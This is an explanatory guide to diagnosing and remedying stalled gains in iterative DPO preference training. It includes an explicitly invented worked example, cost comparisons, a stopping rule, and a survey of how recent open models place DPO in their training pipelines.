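Changing the judge and the responses at the same time can hide the cause of a problem. The Olmo 3 developers upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the responses, and the resulting pairs did no better than their older dataset, and sometimes worse. They suspected that nearly all the new responses were good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected ones. They solved the problem by including some responses from weaker models for every prompt and always using the worst response as the rejected one.

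For the prompt test, the developer should match old and new prompts by topic and by how often the current policy succeeds on them. Adding prompts on a topic does not reliably improve performance on it. In the Olmo 3 experiments, adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. *Ask to Distill* (2026) suggests that new prompts alone may not restore gains. It used a different method from DPO, training a small model to imitate a larger one on code, and created new questions for the improved model before each round. The second and third rounds together added only 0.44 points, even when measured using the best checkpoint from each round.

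A restarted policy can train on a sample of pairs from all rounds, equal in size to the latest batch. This policy has had less training than the continued one, so even if it only matches the continued policy's performance, the result suggests that the earlier rounds left little of value in the weights. If the restart also changes the reference model, the developer needs a third run to separate the effect of restarting from the effect of the new reference.

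For the last test, it is reasonable to double β once or twice. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tried values from 0.025 to 0.4, each double the one before. The larger-β policy should be compared with a checkpoint from the control run at the same KL divergence from the initial model. If the two are equally good, stopping the original run earlier would have worked as well.

### When two causes act together

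Testing one change at a time can miss a remedy that works only in combination with another. If the judge is wrong about the policy's latest responses, using fresh responses without better labels will produce more wrong labels. Better labels alone may do little if the pairs contain answers that the policy no longer writes. The solution is to test neither change, each one alone, and both together.

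*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes two problems that arise together when iterative DPO on mathematics draws many samples per problem. More samples make it more likely that a wrong solution passes an imperfect checker, and they also lead the policy to train on solutions it rarely writes. Drawing more samples to get more pairs may therefore make the labels less accurate and increase the mismatch between the training data and the policy.

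### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A team trains a chat model on the same 10,000 prompts each round. A reward model scores eight responses per prompt, and the team pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The team leaves out any prompt whose eight responses are nearly identical. A separate evaluator measures the length-controlled win rate, and a third, stronger model checks 500 pairs per round.

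| Measurement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate under the evaluator, % | 25.0 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Win rate under the training judge, % | 28 | 41 | 52 | 61 |
| KL divergence from the initial model | 0 | 14 | 33 | 70 |
| Response length, tokens | 310 | 350 | 420 | 540 |
| Entropy per token, nats | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Prompts that yielded a pair, % | | 97 | 96 | 94 |
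| Score gap within pairs | | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Agreement between judges, excluding ties, % | | 78 | 74 | 62 |
| Ties according to the stronger judge, % | | 10 | 11 | 13 |

After round 1, nothing looks wrong. After round 2, the win rate is still rising, but the training judge's scores are rising faster and responses are getting longer. The team decides to continue and watch the judge more closely.

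In round 3, the win rate stops improving. Nearly every prompt still yields a pair, the score gap has barely changed and ties have increased little, so a lack of contrast is unlikely to be the cause. Agreement between the judges has fallen sharply, and in many of the reversals the training judge preferred a longer, repetitive answer. The KL divergence more than doubled during the round, so the later training steps probably used stale responses.

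The team repeats round 3 from the round 2 policy, using 9,000 pairs and three random seeds for each version. To test better labels, it uses the old judge to select the two responses in each pair and the stronger model to label which is better. Each average has a standard error of 1 point.

| Version of round 3 | Win rate, % |
|---|---|
| No change | 37.9 |
| Responses refreshed four times during the round | 36.6 |
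| Better labels | 39.6 |
| Better labels and refreshed responses | 43.1 |
| New prompts | 38.4 |
| Restart from the initial model | 35.0 |
| β doubled | 38.9 |

The difference between two versions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so none of the single changes clearly improves on the control. Together, better labels and refreshed responses add 5.2 points, or 3.7 standard errors. If their separate effects had added up, the combination would have scored 38.3 per cent. It scored 4.8 points more, which is 2.4 standard errors, because this comparison uses four averages and so has a larger standard error of about 2.0 points.

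The team discards the original round 3 and continues from the combined version, keeping the prompts and β the same. If the team had tested only one change at a time, it would have rejected refreshing the responses, because that change alone seemed to make the policy worse.

Six comparisons give roughly a one in four chance that at least one passes the usual 95 per cent test by luck. The improvement here is large enough that this hardly matters, but a smaller one would need confirming with new seeds and test prompts. The diagnosis took 21 training runs. A team with less compute could try each version once and repeat only the control and the most promising ones.

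### What the remedies cost

| Choice | Main cost | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh responses more often | More pauses to generate responses | Fresh pairs beat old ones with the same judge |
| Renew the judge | New labels and another training run | Relabelling helps, or the stronger judge finds many clear reversals |
| Add prompts | Finding prompts and, for checkable tasks, correct answers | Few old prompts yield useful pairs |
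| Restart | Repeating earlier training | The judge or data have improved, but old flaws persist |
| Merge earlier policies | Little compute, but the mixture needs testing | Recent rounds added both progress and flaws |
| Move to online DPO | Generating responses throughout training | Each reduction in the refresh interval helps |
| Move to another online method | The same generation, plus new settings to tune | Online DPO has also stalled, or the rewards do not suit pairs |
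| Stop | Any later improvement is lost | No change gives a gain that holds up when repeated |

Renewing the judge can be slow when labels depend on real users. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, each round of data collection is expected to last days or weeks. A policy that always answers in much the same way also provides little new evidence. The paper suggests collecting some conversations with randomly chosen tones, lengths and emoji use, although the judge's training must then correct for the policy not normally writing in these styles.

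Switching from offline to online training takes much more compute. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests how well models compare texts, estimates that three epochs of offline DPO take about 33 hours on one H100 processor. Three epochs of GRPO, an online method, take about 80 hours on two to four H100s, which is roughly five to ten times as many processor-hours. When answers are long, the difference comes mainly from generating them. In a typical reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which the weight updates needed only 125. Online DPO would need about as much compute for generation.

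Other training methods can produce much larger gains than offline DPO. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) trained one starting model in several ways to answer questions about cause and effect. Offline DPO raised accuracy by 1.4 points to 52.4 per cent, while GRPO reached 93.5 per cent. But the two methods differ in both their loss and the freshness of their responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO in mathematics, so a developer who already runs DPO can try generating responses online before replacing the loss.

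Switching to another offline loss takes fewer resources but is less promising. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs with DPO and, separately, with SimPO. DPO raised the model's average score by 6.2 points and SimPO raised it by 5.2.

Sometimes one extra round aimed at a specific problem is enough to fix it. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to consider other people's interests when giving personal advice. They rebuilt the pairs before each of three epochs, using a frozen copy of the model as judge. To get enough contrast, they drew candidates from ordinary answers, answers written from another person's point of view, and answers to a rewritten version of the request. Afterwards, the models sometimes replied as if they were one of the people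 in the conflict. One more epoch, with pairs that favoured replies in an assistant's voice, fixed this. The pairs built with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on a 32-billion-parameter one, so a team may be able to pay for expensive labels once and reuse them for several models.

### When to stop

A developer can set a stopping rule before the run begins:

1. After each round, compare the new policy with the one from two rounds earlier, prompt by prompt.
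2. If the gain is within the noise, diagnose the latest round as above.
3. If no change gives a gain that holds up when repeated, stop.
4. Keep the earliest checkpoint whose validation score is not clearly below the best, and report its score on separate test prompts.

Slow progress is easier to detect over two rounds than over one. With 805 prompts and a paired standard error of 1.5 points, a 1.5-point gain in one round can't be distinguished from noise, but two such gains total 3 points, or two standard errors. After a round that showed no change, ruling out even a 1-point gain would take a standard error of about 0.5 points, which requires about 7,200 prompts. If several checkpoints are equally good, it makes sense to keep the earliest, because later ones have usually moved further from the initial model. The developer should also stop immediately if a protected ability, such as arithmetic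 or refusing harmful requests, falls by more than the noise.

In the invented example, suppose that rounds 4 and 5 score 44.0 and 43.7 per cent with the new set-up. The gain over two rounds is only 0.6 points from the repeated round 3 policy's 43.1 per cent. If further tests also fail, the team should stop and keep that policy.

No fixed number of rounds suits every task. In the activation study by Zhao and colleagues, the best round on validation data was often the fourth or fifth. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) ran four rounds of a related method in which a small model learns from a larger one. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 55.5 per cent to 58.6, 61.2 and 62.1, then fell to 61.0. Every round needed new responses and another training run, so the third took about as much work as the first but raised accuracy by less than a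 third as much. The paper recommends one or two rounds.

### How recent open models use DPO

Several developers of open models avoid the problem of fading rounds by using DPO as a single stage among other kinds of training:

| Model | Place of DPO | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | After supervised training, before reinforcement learning | One epoch on fixed pairs |
| Instella-MoE | After supervised training | Fixed pairs from the Olmo 3 project |
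| Limite 1B | After distillation from a larger model, before reinforcement learning | One epoch on fixed pairs |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | After supervised training | Online |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | After supervised training and GRPO | Online |

The Olmo 3 developers used DPO because training the model to imitate answers had stopped helping. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 72.9. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO, reaching an average of 74.1 compared with 71.9 without it, although these figures come from one run each.

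These pairs come from two outside models and do not change as the policy improves, which limits what a second round on them could add. Reinforcement learning then provides fresh responses, many with answers that a program can check. When the developers extended that stage for the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 74.2 to 69.1 per cent.

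Mistral AI's report *Ministral 3* (2026) gives different reasons for using DPO. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. It also helped prevent endless, repetitive output, because any response that looped automatically counted as the worse one. For the reasoning models, Mistral applied DPO after GRPO to improve conversation and instruction-following once the models had learned to reason.

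Some developers skip DPO altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that teams often omit preference training for agents and for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It argues that preference training improves style more than correctness. However, DPO improved mathematics and coding in Olmo 3, which is evidence against applying that view to every model.

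Gains can also stall after a switch to reinforcement learning. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small mathematics model, the reward stopped improving by the end of the second reinforcement-learning run. The developers believed that this training mostly strengthened what the model could already do. They identified its weakest topics, then gave it two short stages of supervised training on proofs, solutions from stronger models and some of its own solutions. After each stage, they averaged the new weights with earlier ones to add new abilities while keeping what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. They then began a third reinforcement-learning run.
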